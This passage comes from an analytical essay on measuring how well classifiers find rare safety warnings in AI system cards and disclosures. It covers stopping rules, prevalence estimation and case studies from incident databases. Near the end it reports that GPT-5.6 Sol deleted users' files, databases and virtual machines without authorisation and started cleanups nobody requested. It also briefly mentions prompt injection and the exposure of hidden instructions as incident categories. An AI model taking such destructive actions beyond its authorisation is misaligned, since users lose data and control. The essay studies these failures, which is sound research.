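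Callaghan and Müller-Hansen simulated the rule 100 times on each of 21 collections of research papers, with the target and the confidence level both set to 95%. It missed the target in 3.3% of runs and saved 15% of the reading on average. A variant skips the random reading and treats the most recently read part of the ranked list as a random sample. It missed the target in 1% of runs and saved 17% of the reading. The variant is safe as long as the passages already read were at least as likely to be positive as those left. This condition could fail for warnings if the classifier ranks hedged ones below ordinary text.

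Two common shortcuts did much worse. Stopping after 50 irrelevant papers in a row missed the target in 39% of runs. Estimating the total number of relevant papers from an initial random sample, then reading until that many had turned up, missed it in 40%.

The rule saves the least reading when positives are rare. In one collection, 47 of 5,999 papers were relevant, making them about as rare as the warnings. The ranking had brought up 45 of them when 5,029 papers were still unread. To confirm 95% recall, a reviewer would have had to rule out that three or more relevant papers remained, which would have meant reading more than 3,000 of the unread papers without finding a relevant one.

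Callaghan and Müller-Hansen acknowledge that they did not formally account for checking the rule repeatedly, which makes it more likely that a lucky result will end the review too soon. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) gives an example in which a team sets aside ten known positives, aims for 50% recall, and stops as soon as the review has found five of them. On average, the team will have reached only about 45% recall. The paper's remedy is to fix in advance how many known positives the review must find, with a margin for chance. To show 90% recall with 95% confidence, a team could set aside 29 known positives and continue until the review has found them all, since $0.9^{29}$ is just under 5%. Finding 29 warnings at random would take about 5,800 passages here, so this method requires no less reading than sampling the remainder.

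*Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* (Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison, covering 15 stopping methods on 81 collections of research papers. The table shows some results for a 95% target. Extra reading is the share of the remaining papers that people read after the ranking had reached the target. A negative figure means they stopped too early on average.

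| Stopping method | Runs that missed the target | Average recall | Extra reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test | 0% | 100% | 34% |
| Confidence interval from the classifier's scores | 0% | 100% | 48% |
| Known positives, with a margin for chance | 0% | 100% | 52% |
| Curve fitted to the rate of discovery | 23% | 84% | 37% |
| Total estimated from an initial random sample | 51% | 89% | 14% |
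| Total estimated from the classifier's scores | 91% | 24% | −28% |

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test was the only method that never stopped before reaching its target at any setting. Müller-Hansen also co-wrote the comparison, but the result agrees with the theory and with earlier tests. A bigger limitation for safety warnings is that Repke and colleagues left out collections with very few relevant papers. In the collections they used, an average of 5% of papers were relevant, ten times the assumed prevalence of warnings, so the extra reading would probably be much greater for warnings.

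Many reviewers who stop screening early don't report how they decided when to stop. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* found that 57 of 96 research reviews that let software exclude papers that no one had read gave no stopping rule. Without that rule, readers can't judge how much a review may have missed.

Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) drop the recall target in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*. Like their value-of-information rule, the paper's two methods stop when the evidence seems to settle a question, here whether a medical test's accuracy is above or below a threshold. Confidence Boundary stops when the running estimate is more than one margin of error from the threshold. Harmonic Shrinkage sets a band around the threshold that narrows as studies accumulate, and stops if every estimate so far has been outside the band on the same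 side.

Confidence Boundary and Harmonic Shrinkage were evaluated on 135 questions from medical reviews, each with one threshold for the test's sensitivity and one for its false positive rate. Confidence Boundary gave the same conclusion as the full evidence in 93% of cases for sensitivity and 97% for false positives, after finding 42% and 31% of the relevant studies. Harmonic Shrinkage found about 18% of the studies and matched the full evidence in 81% and 89% of cases. A rule that stopped at 70% recall, which requires knowing the total number of relevant studies in advance, matched it in 89% and 96%.

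Most of these conclusions evidently did not require high recall. But neither method estimates how many studies it missed, so neither can support a claim that a list of warnings is nearly complete. Both methods also depend on the early studies being representative. In a ranked list of safety warnings, the explicit ones come first, so an estimate based on them could appear stable and still be wrong.

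### Correcting a count without finding every warning

A researcher who wants to know how common warnings are doesn't need to find each one, but does need to correct the count of flags. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that treating predicted labels as real ones makes researchers report differences that don't exist too often. Prediction-powered inference corrects the count with a random sample of human labels. If $g_i$ is 1 for a flagged passage and 0 otherwise, $y_i$ is the human label, and the sample has $n$ of the collection's $N$ passages, the estimated prevalence is

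$$\hat\pi=\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{\text{all}}g_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{sample}}\left(y_i-\lambda g_i\right)$$

With $\lambda=1$, the first term is the share of passages flagged, which is 5% for B. The second term is the average error in the sample, counting each false alarm as −1 and each missed warning as +1. A typical sample of 2,000 has about 90 more false alarms than missed warnings, so the second term is −4.5 percentage points and the estimate is 0.5%, which is correct.

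For any fixed $\lambda$, the estimate is right on average, even if the classifier is poor. But with B and $\lambda=1$, it is far less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone, because the number of false alarms varies so much from sample to sample. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that a suitable $\lambda$ avoids this loss of precision. For B, the best value is about 0.09, which gives the flags almost no weight.

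Design-based supervised learning also corrects predictions with human labels, but lets some passages have a higher chance of being labelled than others. If $\pi_i$ is passage $i$'s chance, and $R_i$ is 1 if people labelled it and 0 if not, the method replaces each prediction with

$$\tilde y_i=g_i+\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\left(y_i-g_i\right)$$

A team could label all the passages B flagged ($\pi_i=1$) and 1,000 of the 19,000 others ($\pi_i=1/19$). Each false alarm then counts as zero, and each missed warning in the sample counts as 19. The table compares the typical error (one standard error) in the estimated total of 100 warnings when the team has 2,000 labels.

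| How the team uses 2,000 labels | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Random sample, ignoring the classifier | 30 |
| Random sample with B's flags, $\lambda=1$ | 88 |
| Random sample with B's flags, best $\lambda$ | 29 |
| Random sample with A's flags, best $\lambda$ | 22 |
| All of B's flags and 1,000 random unflagged passages | 9 |

With a simple random sample, the precise classifier A helps more than B. The reduction in variance equals the square of the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0.67 for A and 0.29 for B. B becomes useful for counting when people check everything it flags. Even then, a margin of ±9 would be misleading, because about three quarters of such samples contain no missed warning and give an estimate of exactly 95.

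Both methods need labels from a random sample because they assume that errors in the sample represent errors in the whole collection. As Silcock and Löwe explain, every document must have a known, nonzero chance of being labelled. A keyword search breaks this condition because a warning without a keyword can't be selected, so the correction can never include it. Most active learning breaks it too, because the classifier picks the passages without any random draw.

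*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) combines random sampling with a preference for passages the model is uncertain about. The method gives every unlabelled passage at least a minimum chance of being drawn and records the probability of each draw. The estimates are then right on average at any sample size, although the usual confidence intervals can be too narrow in small samples. A team that did not record these probabilities while training its classifier has to draw a new random sample before it can correct its count of warnings.

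## How classifiers have performed on disclosures and incident reports

Researchers have tested classifiers on company reports, incident databases, food regulations and programmers' comments, and some of the classifiers found more than 90% of the positives. However, positives were far more common in nearly all of this text than the 0.5% assumed here, and few of the researchers labelled a random sample of everything the classifier might have missed.

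### Company reports

*The AI Risk Observatory*, published in October 2026, examined what 1,362 UK listed companies disclosed about AI in 9,821 annual reports. A keyword filter first kept only passages containing a term from a fixed list, such as "machine learning", "chatbot" or "OpenAI", along with the two paragraphs before and after each match. This left 24,189 passages.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash then labelled these passages in two stages. In the first, it labelled each passage as describing the company's own use of AI (adoption), a risk from AI, a supplier of AI (vendor), harm that AI had already caused, or none of these, and a passage could have several labels. In the second, it sorted the risks into ten categories and rated how specific each statement was. The model also gave each first-stage label a confidence between 0 and 1, and the researchers kept every label that scored at least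 0.2, a low threshold that favours recall.

To validate the first stage, one person labelled 474 passages from 30 reports. Recall was 97% for both risk and adoption, 96% for general remarks about AI and 91% for vendors. Precision was 82% for risk, 67% for vendors, 58% for general remarks and 57% for adoption.

The risk label missed about three of the 101 validation passages that mentioned a risk and raised about 22 false alarms among the other 373. With the same error rates on 20,000 passages containing 100 warnings, it would find 97 warnings and raise about 1,150 false alarms, close to classifier B's results. Its precision would fall from 82% to about 8% because only 0.5% of those passages contain warnings, whereas 21% of the validation passages mentioned a risk.

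The recall figures are probably too high, because the researchers corrected the human labels after comparing them with the classifier's.

The keyword filter is a bigger gap, because all 474 passages had already passed it. If the filter kept 80% of all risk statements and the classifier found 97% of those, overall recall would be about 78%. The researchers acknowledge that the filter misses indirect wording such as "intelligent systems", but they didn't estimate how much, which would require labeling a random sample of paragraphs that contain none of the terms. The filter would also work poorly on system cards. For example, the invented warning "In two test runs, the model deleted the log of its own commands" contains no term on the list, so it would pass only if a nearby paragraph had one.

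The harm label is the closest to a warning about an observed failure. Gemini flagged 40 of the 474 passages as harm, and all 40 flags were wrong. Its recall on this label is unknown because the validation set contained no real examples of harm for it to find or miss.

After finding the 40 errors, the researchers read every passage in the collection labelled as harm. There were only nine, from seven reports, and five of them, from four reports, described incidents that AI had really caused. It is odd that the validation produced 40 harm flags from 474 passages while the full collection produced nine from 24,189. A change to the prompt or the model between the two runs might explain the difference, but in that case the validation tested a different harm classifier from the one used for the final count.

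Reading the nine flagged passages measures the classifier's precision, but not how many harms it missed in the other 24,180. The 474 validation passages contained no harms, but even if they had been a random sample, that result would be consistent with a rate of up to 0.6%, or about 150 passages in the collection. They weren't random, because they came from large companies' reports published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers think harms are nearly absent because companies report incidents elsewhere. That is plausible, but this validation can't rule out that the classifier missed some harms. Other researchers have approached the question by matching known incidents to securities filings.

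Unequal precision also distorts comparisons between labels. The number of flagged passages equals the true number times recall divided by precision, so the classifier overcounts adoption by about 70% and risk by about 18%. In 2025, 45.2% of reports had an adoption flag and 41.2% had a risk flag. More reports could actually mention risk than adoption, depending on how many of the false adoption flags fell in reports that don't mention adoption. The growth in reports that mention AI risk, from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, is much too large for errors of this size to explain.

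The second stage, which assigned ten risk categories, was less reliable. The researchers measured agreement as the number of labels that the person and the model shared, divided by the number that either had assigned. It averaged 0.73 for the first stage but only 0.33 for the second. The researchers suspect that the model's longer lists of categories were often right. Still, a team shouldn't rely on a classifier to identify which kinds of hazard a developer discusses just because it finds most mentions of risk.

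*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of 200 of the world's largest companies, used more human checking. A language model screened 13,999 search results, and a person read the documents it recommended and scanned the ones it rejected. The researchers kept 539 documents and searched them for keywords. A model then coded the matching passages against 24 AI risks, and people reviewed each company's result on each risk. The researchers also emailed the companies to ask for corrections and missing documents, and 16 of the 173 companies they reached replied.

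The study found that 32 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination and only 15% acknowledged misalignment. Findings like these depend on recall, because missing a single sentence can cause a company that acknowledged a risk to be counted as one that didn't. Human review makes such errors less likely, but an acknowledgement that contained none of the keywords could still be missed. The sample also leaves out several leading AI developers because they weren't publicly listed.

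### Incident databases

Incident databases pose a different problem, because someone has already found the incidents and the classifier only has to sort them. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, publishes a list of the ten most important security risks in applications built on language models. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson compared the list's expert ranking with public incident records. Three language models each sorted the incidents into 20 categories or marked them as out of scope, which gave 6,639 usable labels.

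Lambros and Wilson checked 323 labels by hand. A reviewer also judged 1,200 incidents from their text before seeing the models' votes. Precision, the share of labels that were correct, was 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads. It was only 13% for weaknesses in the databases where applications store text as embeddings. The models mostly confused these incidents with data poisoning.

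Some of the confusion arises because the categories overlap. Precision was 31% for the exposure of a model's hidden instructions, partly because attackers often expose the instructions to write a better prompt injection, so one incident can belong to both categories. Another category had a precision of 33%, but Lambros and Wilson had checked only one incident in it, so the 90% interval runs from 3% to 78%.

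They used these measurements to correct the counts. In its simplest form, the correction is

$$\text{true number}\approx\text{number flagged}\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

Low precision by itself lowers the estimate of how many incidents are real, and only missed incidents raise it. For example, if a classifier labels 100 incidents with 13% precision, about 13 labels are correct, and if those are half of the real incidents, the true number is about 26. Lambros and Wilson write instead that low precision calls for a large upward correction.

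The correction is much less reliable for 342 incidents of wider social harm, which came from a database of news summaries. All 323 hand checks were on security incidents, so precision on the social harms is unknown, and recall on them is unmeasured for 16 of the 20 categories. The statistical model instead assumes an average precision of 50% and a recall of about 1%. That recall means 99 missed incidents for every one found, so the assumption can affect the corrected count far more than the data do.

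Even so, a baseline classifier's labels ranked the categories by frequency in nearly the same order as the adjudicated labels, with a rank correlation of 0.918. The baseline's labels could therefore be good enough to compare common problems with rare ones, even if many individual labels were wrong. But it never labeled an incident "out of scope", although roughly 38% of the adjudicated incidents belonged in no category. In a search for warnings, a classifier that always assigned a category would raise false alarms on ordinary text.

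MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares eight language models with people, but on only ten incidents. Two expert reviewers classified each incident independently, then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels. On severity of harm, type of risk and its cause, several models matched those labels at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. On the risk level under the EU's AI Act, four of the eight models agreed with the final labels less than chance would predict.

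The human baseline for severity is a low standard to match, since the reviewers' weighted kappa was only 0.31. The comparison also favours the models because it measures them against labels that two people had discussed, while it measures each reviewer against the other's first attempt. A fairer test would compare both the models and each reviewer's first attempt with labels from a third person.

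After the researchers added five clarifications to the prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human baseline on all five classifications. They based the clarifications on the models' errors on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may not carry over to new ones. They plan to hold out a separate set. Every text in the pilot contains an incident, so the pilot measures agreement about known incidents and can't show how many incidents a model would find or how many false alarms it would raise.

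### Different accounts of the same case

People often write several accounts of one incident, and a classifier's score can depend on which account it is given. Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The record is part of the task* by keeping the cases and their correct labels fixed and changing only the text.

The first test used 5,792 repairs of aircraft cockpit displays, and the classifier had to identify which parts the workshop had replaced. The F1 score, averaged over the four possible answers, was 0.33 when the classifier read the customer's complaint, 0.78 for the technician's report and 0.91 for the description of the repair. Switching models changed the score by no more than 0.09. A customer may know only that the screen goes blank, while the technician has already traced the fault. Only the customer's complaint exists before a display arrives, so testing on technicians'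 reports could overstate how well the classifier would predict which parts to order at that stage.

On aviation safety reports, models trained on the first reporter's account did much worse on a second person's account of the same event, with F1 falling by 0.17 to 0.19. The loss disappeared when the second account was about as long as the first, so brevity and missing detail probably caused most of it. Similarly, a classifier trained on full accounts might recognise the section on the sandbox incident in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 but miss the half-sentence about it in the summary.

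In 16,626 US vehicle recalls, classifiers identified the faulty component best from the manufacturer's summary of the defect. F1 was 0.12 lower when they used the description of the danger and 0.15 lower when they used the description of the remedy. Identifying a component is a different task from finding warnings, but the result is consistent with the difficulty of classifying passages that reveal a failure only by describing the developer's fix.

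The study also found that labels were more likely to be wrong when classifiers labeled two accounts of the same flight differently. Whatever share of cases was reviewed, from 1% to 30%, checking these disagreements caught more errors than checking the labels with the lowest confidence. A team could likewise compare a system card with the developer's separate incident report and read both closely when their labels differ. But Ihshaish and colleagues balanced the aviation reports so that half were positive, which means their results don't show how many flags people would have to read in practice.

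Some apparent classifier errors were problems with the labels. Maintenance engineers reviewed 168 repairs in which the classifier's answer differed from the parts record. In 126 of them, the technician's text was inconsistent with the parts record, and 35 were clear errors by the classifier. The engineers could see the classifier's answer, which may have influenced them.

### Choosing recall or precision

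In *Classification of Safety Events at Nuclear Sites using Large Language Models (LLMs)*, de Costa, Anwar and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 an early, broad prompt meant to catch every safety record, along with 100,000 records from nuclear power stations, 9,642 of which concerned safety. GPT-4 found 99.2% of the safety records but also flagged 78% of the others, so people would have had to read about 80,000 records. Station staff, like AI developers, tend to mention safety in almost any report. A later prompt and a stricter threshold cut false alarms to 23% of the non-safety records, but recall fell to 78%.

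Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot (2025) found a similar trade-off between two ways of using GPT-4o to classify Canadian and US food-safety regulations. They were looking for rules that matter to designers of food-monitoring software, such as limits on storage temperature. After further training on 688 provisions, the model had 87% recall and 89% precision. Without that training, but with five examples in its prompt, it had 97% recall and 65% precision. Hassani and colleagues consider recall more important for this task.

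The prompted model's precision was 65%, compared with the 56% that flagging everything would have given, since 224 of the 400 test provisions were relevant. The model flagged about 334 provisions. It found about 22 more relevant ones than the trained model but raised about 93 more false alarms, or about four for each extra relevant provision. That is worthwhile if missing a relevant provision is more than four times as bad as reading an irrelevant one. If only 0.5% of passages contained warnings, the same error rates would give about 13,200 false alarms for every 97 warnings found, and the team would still have to read two thirds of the text.

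The five examples were also unusually good, because Hassani and colleagues chose them after studying hundreds of provisions. A team that knows only ten warnings has much less to choose from. Hassani and colleagues had ten or fewer training examples for four of their concepts. On these, the small language model BERT had precision and recall below 5%, and the GPT models did better but still poorly. The researchers used keywords for these concepts instead. For pathogens, the keywords had a reported precision of 44% and recall of 66%, though the test set contained only four such provisions.

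Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put precision first in *SeRe*. They wanted a large collection of comments in which programmers point out security problems in one another's code, so that other researchers could train and test software on it. Nobody would check each comment before use, so false positives would end up in the collection. They trained five small language models and accepted a comment only if at least four flagged it.

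The test sample had 3,727 randomly chosen comments, 151 of them about security. The five models together found 64 of the 151 and raised only five false alarms, for 42% recall and 93% precision. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the researchers had only prompted, found 108 with 89 false alarms, and GPT-4o found 116 with 163. A keyword search found just 19. Its accuracy was 93.2%, lower than the 95.9% that flagging nothing would have scored.

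Replacing the five models with Gemini adds about two false alarms for each extra comment found, and replacing Gemini with GPT-4o adds about nine. The five models, the most precise option, are therefore the best of the three only if a miss is less than about twice as bad as a false alarm. They may suit someone building a training collection, where a missing example does little harm, but they would be a poor choice for someone looking for a security hole.

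The precise collection is also far from complete. If 4% of all 373,824 review comments concern security, the total is about 15,100, and Zhao and colleagues extracted 6,732. The missed comments often mixed a security problem with other subjects or with code, or described a rare kind of problem. Warnings that take up half a sentence in a system card resemble the mixed comments. The training method may have contributed to the misses, because in each round people labelled comments on which the five models disagreed and confirmed those that all five flagged, but never saw those that all five rejected.

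Zhao and colleagues also tested their classifier on two older collections that other researchers had built using security keywords. Recall on those collections was 75% and 85%, compared with 42% on the random comments. The collections may differ in other ways, but one would expect this gap if keywords select the easier cases.

The table compares the main results. Prevalence and the number of positives refer to the test data.

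| Task | Prevalence | Labelled positives | Recall | Precision | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Risk Observatory*: AI risks in company reports | 21% | 101 | 97% | 82% | Passages without a keyword |
| The same study: harm from AI | 0% | 0 | Undefined | 0% | Any real harm |
| Lambros and Wilson: types of security incident | Varies by category | 1,200 incidents adjudicated in all | Varies by category | 13–93% | Precision on social harms, and recall on them for 16 of 20 categories |
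| MIT: classifying known incidents | All are incidents | 10 | Not measured | Not measured | Finding incidents in other text |
| Ihshaish and colleagues: replaced aircraft parts | Four classes | 1,159 repairs | F1 only: 0.33–0.91 | F1 only | Searching for rare cases |
| Hassani and colleagues: food rules, five examples | 56% | 224 | 97% | 65% | Text with few positives |
| The same study: food rules, after training | 56% | 224 | 87% | 89% | Text with few positives |
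| Zhao and colleagues: security comments, five trained models | 4% | 151 | 42% | 93% | Effect of training for recall |
| The same study: GPT-4o | 4% | 151 | 77% | 42% | Other thresholds |

### System cards

No published study appears to have trained a classifier on a few positive examples and measured its recall on system cards. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) comes closest in the documents it used. The researchers used software to extract candidate safety claims from the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then checked the candidates by hand. They identified 56 claims about self-harm, violent content and bias.

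They wanted to test the claims against the models, so they collected reassurances as well as warnings. One claim, clearly a warning, is that models "will, without extensive jailbreaks, occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts". Another, a reassurance, is that a model does not produce stereotyped outputs. If a tool extracted both kinds, someone would still have to separate them, and two cards are too few to show how it would perform on another developer's documents.

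In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) used language models to rate how fully developers document subjects such as deception and jailbreaks. A search service retrieved text about each subject, and three models classified the coverage as detailed, superficial or absent by majority vote. Scoring the documentation of 50 AI models cost less than $3. The majority vote doesn't measure recall, because all three models received the same search results. If the search missed a relevant page, the models could label a real disclosure as absent. This risk is considerable, since Mamirov and colleagues found information about a model's use under 97 different headings.

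For a team working on system cards, the error rates in these studies are more useful than the precision figures, because precision depends on how common the positives are. A classifier with GPT-4o's error rates on the programmers' comments would find 77 warnings in the 20,000 passages and raise about 907 false alarms. With the error rates of the five trained models, it would find 42 warnings and raise about 28 false alarms. Classifier B, with 95 warnings and 905 false alarms, is therefore somewhat optimistic, although results for the risk label in the company reports came close to it. Newer models may do better, but hedged warnings may be harder to recognise than the positives in these studies.

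A test on system cards would also have to deal with copied text. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) covers 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Only 14% had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact duplicates. If a team splits such text at random, copies of the same warning will end up in both the training set and the test set, and the classifier can find the test copies by memorizing the text. Ihshaish and colleagues avoided this with the vehicle recalls by keeping all filings with identical text in the same set.

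Testing on later documents is a further safeguard. *RecallRisk-BERT* (2026), which compares three models on 54,165 records of US medical device recalls, shows why. All three scored lower on later records than on a random split, and the model that ranked first on the random split came last on the later records. On the random split, the language model, also called RecallRisk-BERT, found 89.9% of the most serious recalls with 89.7% precision, while a simpler model found 84.3% with 98.0% precision.

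The study recommends that future tests measure how many of the most serious cases a model finds when the amount of review work is fixed. For system cards, a team could train a classifier on last year's cards and have people label a sample from this year's without seeing the classifier's scores. The team could then estimate how many of this year's warnings are among the 500 highest-scoring passages, if 500 is all it has time to read.

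## Warnings that a better classifier would not have caught

When people say that a warning was missed before an AI system caused harm, they may mean that the developer never published one, that nobody found it in the documents, or that people found it and did nothing. Recall measures only the share of warnings in the text that the classifier flags. Even a classifier with perfect recall can't flag a hazard that the developer left out or make anyone act on the passages it flags.

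### Hazards that companies never disclosed

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, measured how often companies had disclosed a hazard before it caused harm. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. They also collected 18,229 filings that 328 of the companies involved had made to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). These companies must disclose any risk that a reasonable investor would probably consider important.

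The researchers used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to assign each incident one of 24 risk types from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks that researchers have described. They then used the model to find the same types in the risk sections of the filings, giving it only the sentences that named AI or an AI technique and the sentences before and after them. Of the 7,495 resulting passages, 2,367 disclosed an AI risk.

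For each incident, the researchers checked whether a company involved had disclosed that type of risk beforehand, and whether it afterward disclosed the risk in its next regular filing or reported the incident separately. They had filings from both before and after 1,901 incidents. Most of the others involved no company that files with the SEC.

| When the company disclosed the risk type | Incidents | Share |
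|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned in its filings that its AI might produce "harmful content". In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet's filings did not mention that type of harm before or afterwards, so a better classifier would not have found a warning about it there.

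Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of the 796 system failures, in which AI made errors, malfunctioned or came under attack. They did so for only 2% of the 169 social harms, such as disinformation, surveillance and the concentration of power. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest this is because a car crash can cost the company money, while damage to public debate rarely gives anyone a claim against it. Chance doesn't explain the gap. When they shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year, 54% of system failures and 29% of social harms had an earlier disclosure, compared with 62% and 1% in the real data.

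Since ChatGPT's release, the share of incidents whose risk type the company never disclosed has fallen from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For social harms, the share has been 96% since 2024. An omission doesn't show that a company broke the law, because the disclosure rules protect investors, and a harm to the public may not matter to investors. The sample excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet.

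### How reliable the absences are

The 50% figure also depends on recall, because any disclosure the screening missed counts as absent. Allmendinger and colleagues compared the model's coding with a person's on 100 incidents and a random sample of 100 passages, and the two agreed closely, with kappas of 0.92 and 0.89. Two Claude models also reread the matched passages for 94 incidents whose risk type the company had disclosed both beforehand and afterward. For 89 of the 94, each model judged that the passage described the harm that had occurred.

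That second check measures precision, so it shows that the disclosures they found were nearly always real, but not how many they missed. The model received only passages that had passed a keyword filter, whose list includes "robotaxis" but not "robots". A warning about warehouse robots would get through only if the same sentence or a neighbouring one also named AI. This could matter for incidents such as one in 2018, when a machine in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital. The researchers count that incident as never disclosed.

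A direct test would be to have people read the full risk sections of the relevant filings for a random sample of the 950 incidents. If they found no overlooked disclosure in the filings for 60 incidents, the rule of three would put the upper limit on false absences at about 5%, or roughly 48 incidents. This takes far fewer readings than searching for five rare warnings among 19,000 passages, because the aim is to check a large group of absences.

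Overlooked disclosures would probably not change the main result much. If the screening found 90% of the incidents with a disclosure, the true number would be about 1,049 instead of 944, and the share never disclosed would fall to 45%. Even if it found only half of the disclosures of social harms, the true disclosure rate for those harms would be about 5%.

The matching also errs in the other direction. About half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence. For example, the researchers accept Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed" as disclosure of a chatbot's false statements. A stricter standard would leave more incidents undisclosed. Even when any mention of any harm from AI counts as disclosure, 26% of incidents remain undisclosed.

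### What model cards leave out

Developers' own documents have similar gaps. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* covers model cards on Hugging Face up to July 2024. Of the 64,116 cards with a risk section, about 85% contained no real information about risks, mostly because the developer had left the default template in place. The catalog uses GPT-4o to sort the risks in the remaining cards by type, and compares them with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which draws on news reports.

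| Type of risk | Share of risks in model cards | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

Developers wrote mostly about how a model might fail and much less about how people might misuse it. One card for a video model listed the risk "outputs realistic faces", which, according to the catalogue, is too vague to help anyone prevent a deepfake scam. A classifier could flag the phrase, but the reader would still not learn what to guard against.

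These percentages are shares of a total, so a developer who adds a paragraph on bias lowers the share for malicious use without removing any text about it. News reports also cover some harms more than others. The comparison is therefore good evidence that developers pay relatively little attention to misuse, but it can't show that a particular card should have mentioned it. Most of these cards are much shorter than the system cards of large developers, which usually cover misuse.

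### The GPT-5.6 deletions

OpenAI found a hazard in GPT-5.6, published a warning about it, and released the model anyway. The system card opens with the six most important things to know. The first is mainly about hacking ability, but its last sentence adds that GPT-5.6 goes beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, "though absolute rates remain low".

The details come much later. In simulations of coding work inside the company, the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, more often took actions that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". OpenAI's first example is deleting data from cloud storage without asking for approval. In one real case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working files.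 Sol later acknowledged that some unsaved work might have been lost. OpenAI advised users to supervise the model on coding tasks, especially long ones.

A separate section on accidental data loss is more reassuring. OpenAI writes that Sol "remains strong at avoiding data overwrites", though it scored slightly below GPT-5.5. Earlier models had run with extra instructions to be cautious, and OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 to work without them.

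The warning came before the reports of damage. OpenAI began a preview of the GPT-5.6 models on June 26, 2026 (Schenck, *OpenAI details what to expect from the three new models*, 2026), at first giving access only to a "small group of trusted partners" (Moon, *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*, 2026). *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, dates the preview's system card to two weeks before the general release and quotes its warning about careless and destructive actions. OpenAI published the full card and made the models generally available on July 9. Two days later, a machine-written Chinese news item, *GPT-5.6 Sol上线2天曝删文件bug，前HyperWrite CEO中招，文件恢复概率极低* (金融界, 2026), reported that the investor Matt Shumer had lost his files.

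*OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) summarised losses that three developers had described by July 15. Shumer wrote that Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac, and acknowledged giving it full access. Bruno Lemos wrote that it had wiped a live database, and posted a screenshot of the model's message that it had run destructive tests by mistake. Joey Kudish wrote that it had finished his task correctly, then begun a cleanup he hadn't requested and deleted files from his home directory. He recovered them from backups. These are the users' own accounts, and Ticong noted that nobody had confirmed a single underlying flaw.

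OpenAI then confirmed that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files without authorisation, but called the cases rare and an honest mistake, according to Jucan's *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor* (2026). One condition OpenAI identified was that users had given its coding tool full access, according to 鹭羽's *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (2026). Another machine-written item, DoNews' *OpenAI回应GPT-5.6 Sol误删用户文件事件*, adds that the model had wrongly overwritten the setting that programs use to find the user's home directory. OpenAI's statement does not confirm every detail of the three accounts.

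Incident databases can blur the distinction between reported and established harms. In the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, the AI-generated summary describes the deletions as reported by developers, but the AI-generated explanation below it presents them as fact. Allmendinger and colleagues took 6,129 of their 9,001 incidents from the same OECD database, and their coding rules accept harms that people have only alleged.

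Better recall would have added little in this case. Warnings of the hazard appear in at least three places in the card: the opening summary, the description of severe actions and the account of the virtual machines. A classifier with 60% recall and independent errors would miss all three passages $0.4^3=6.4\%$ of the time. The errors probably aren't independent, but the passage on the virtual machines is explicit enough that even a classifier that flags sparingly should catch it.

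It would have been harder to decide what to do about the warning. "Absolute rates remain low" may be true even if there are many accidents. To use invented numbers, if Sol deleted important data in one of every 100,000 coding sessions, and people ran a million sessions a day, ten people would lose data every day. OpenAI also cautions that its results from internal use don't directly measure safety for outside users. Someone who had read the card could still have made backups and refused the model full access. For developers who hadn't read it, the failure was that the warning never reached them.

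### Is effort spent on recall misplaced?

Someone could conclude from these cases that researchers should spend less time improving recall and more on getting developers to disclose hazards and getting people to act on them. A simple model shows when that is right. Let $d$ be the share of hazards that developers disclose, $R$ the share of those that the screening finds, and $a$ the share of the found hazards that lead to action. The share of all hazards that lead to action is

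$$d\times R\times a$$

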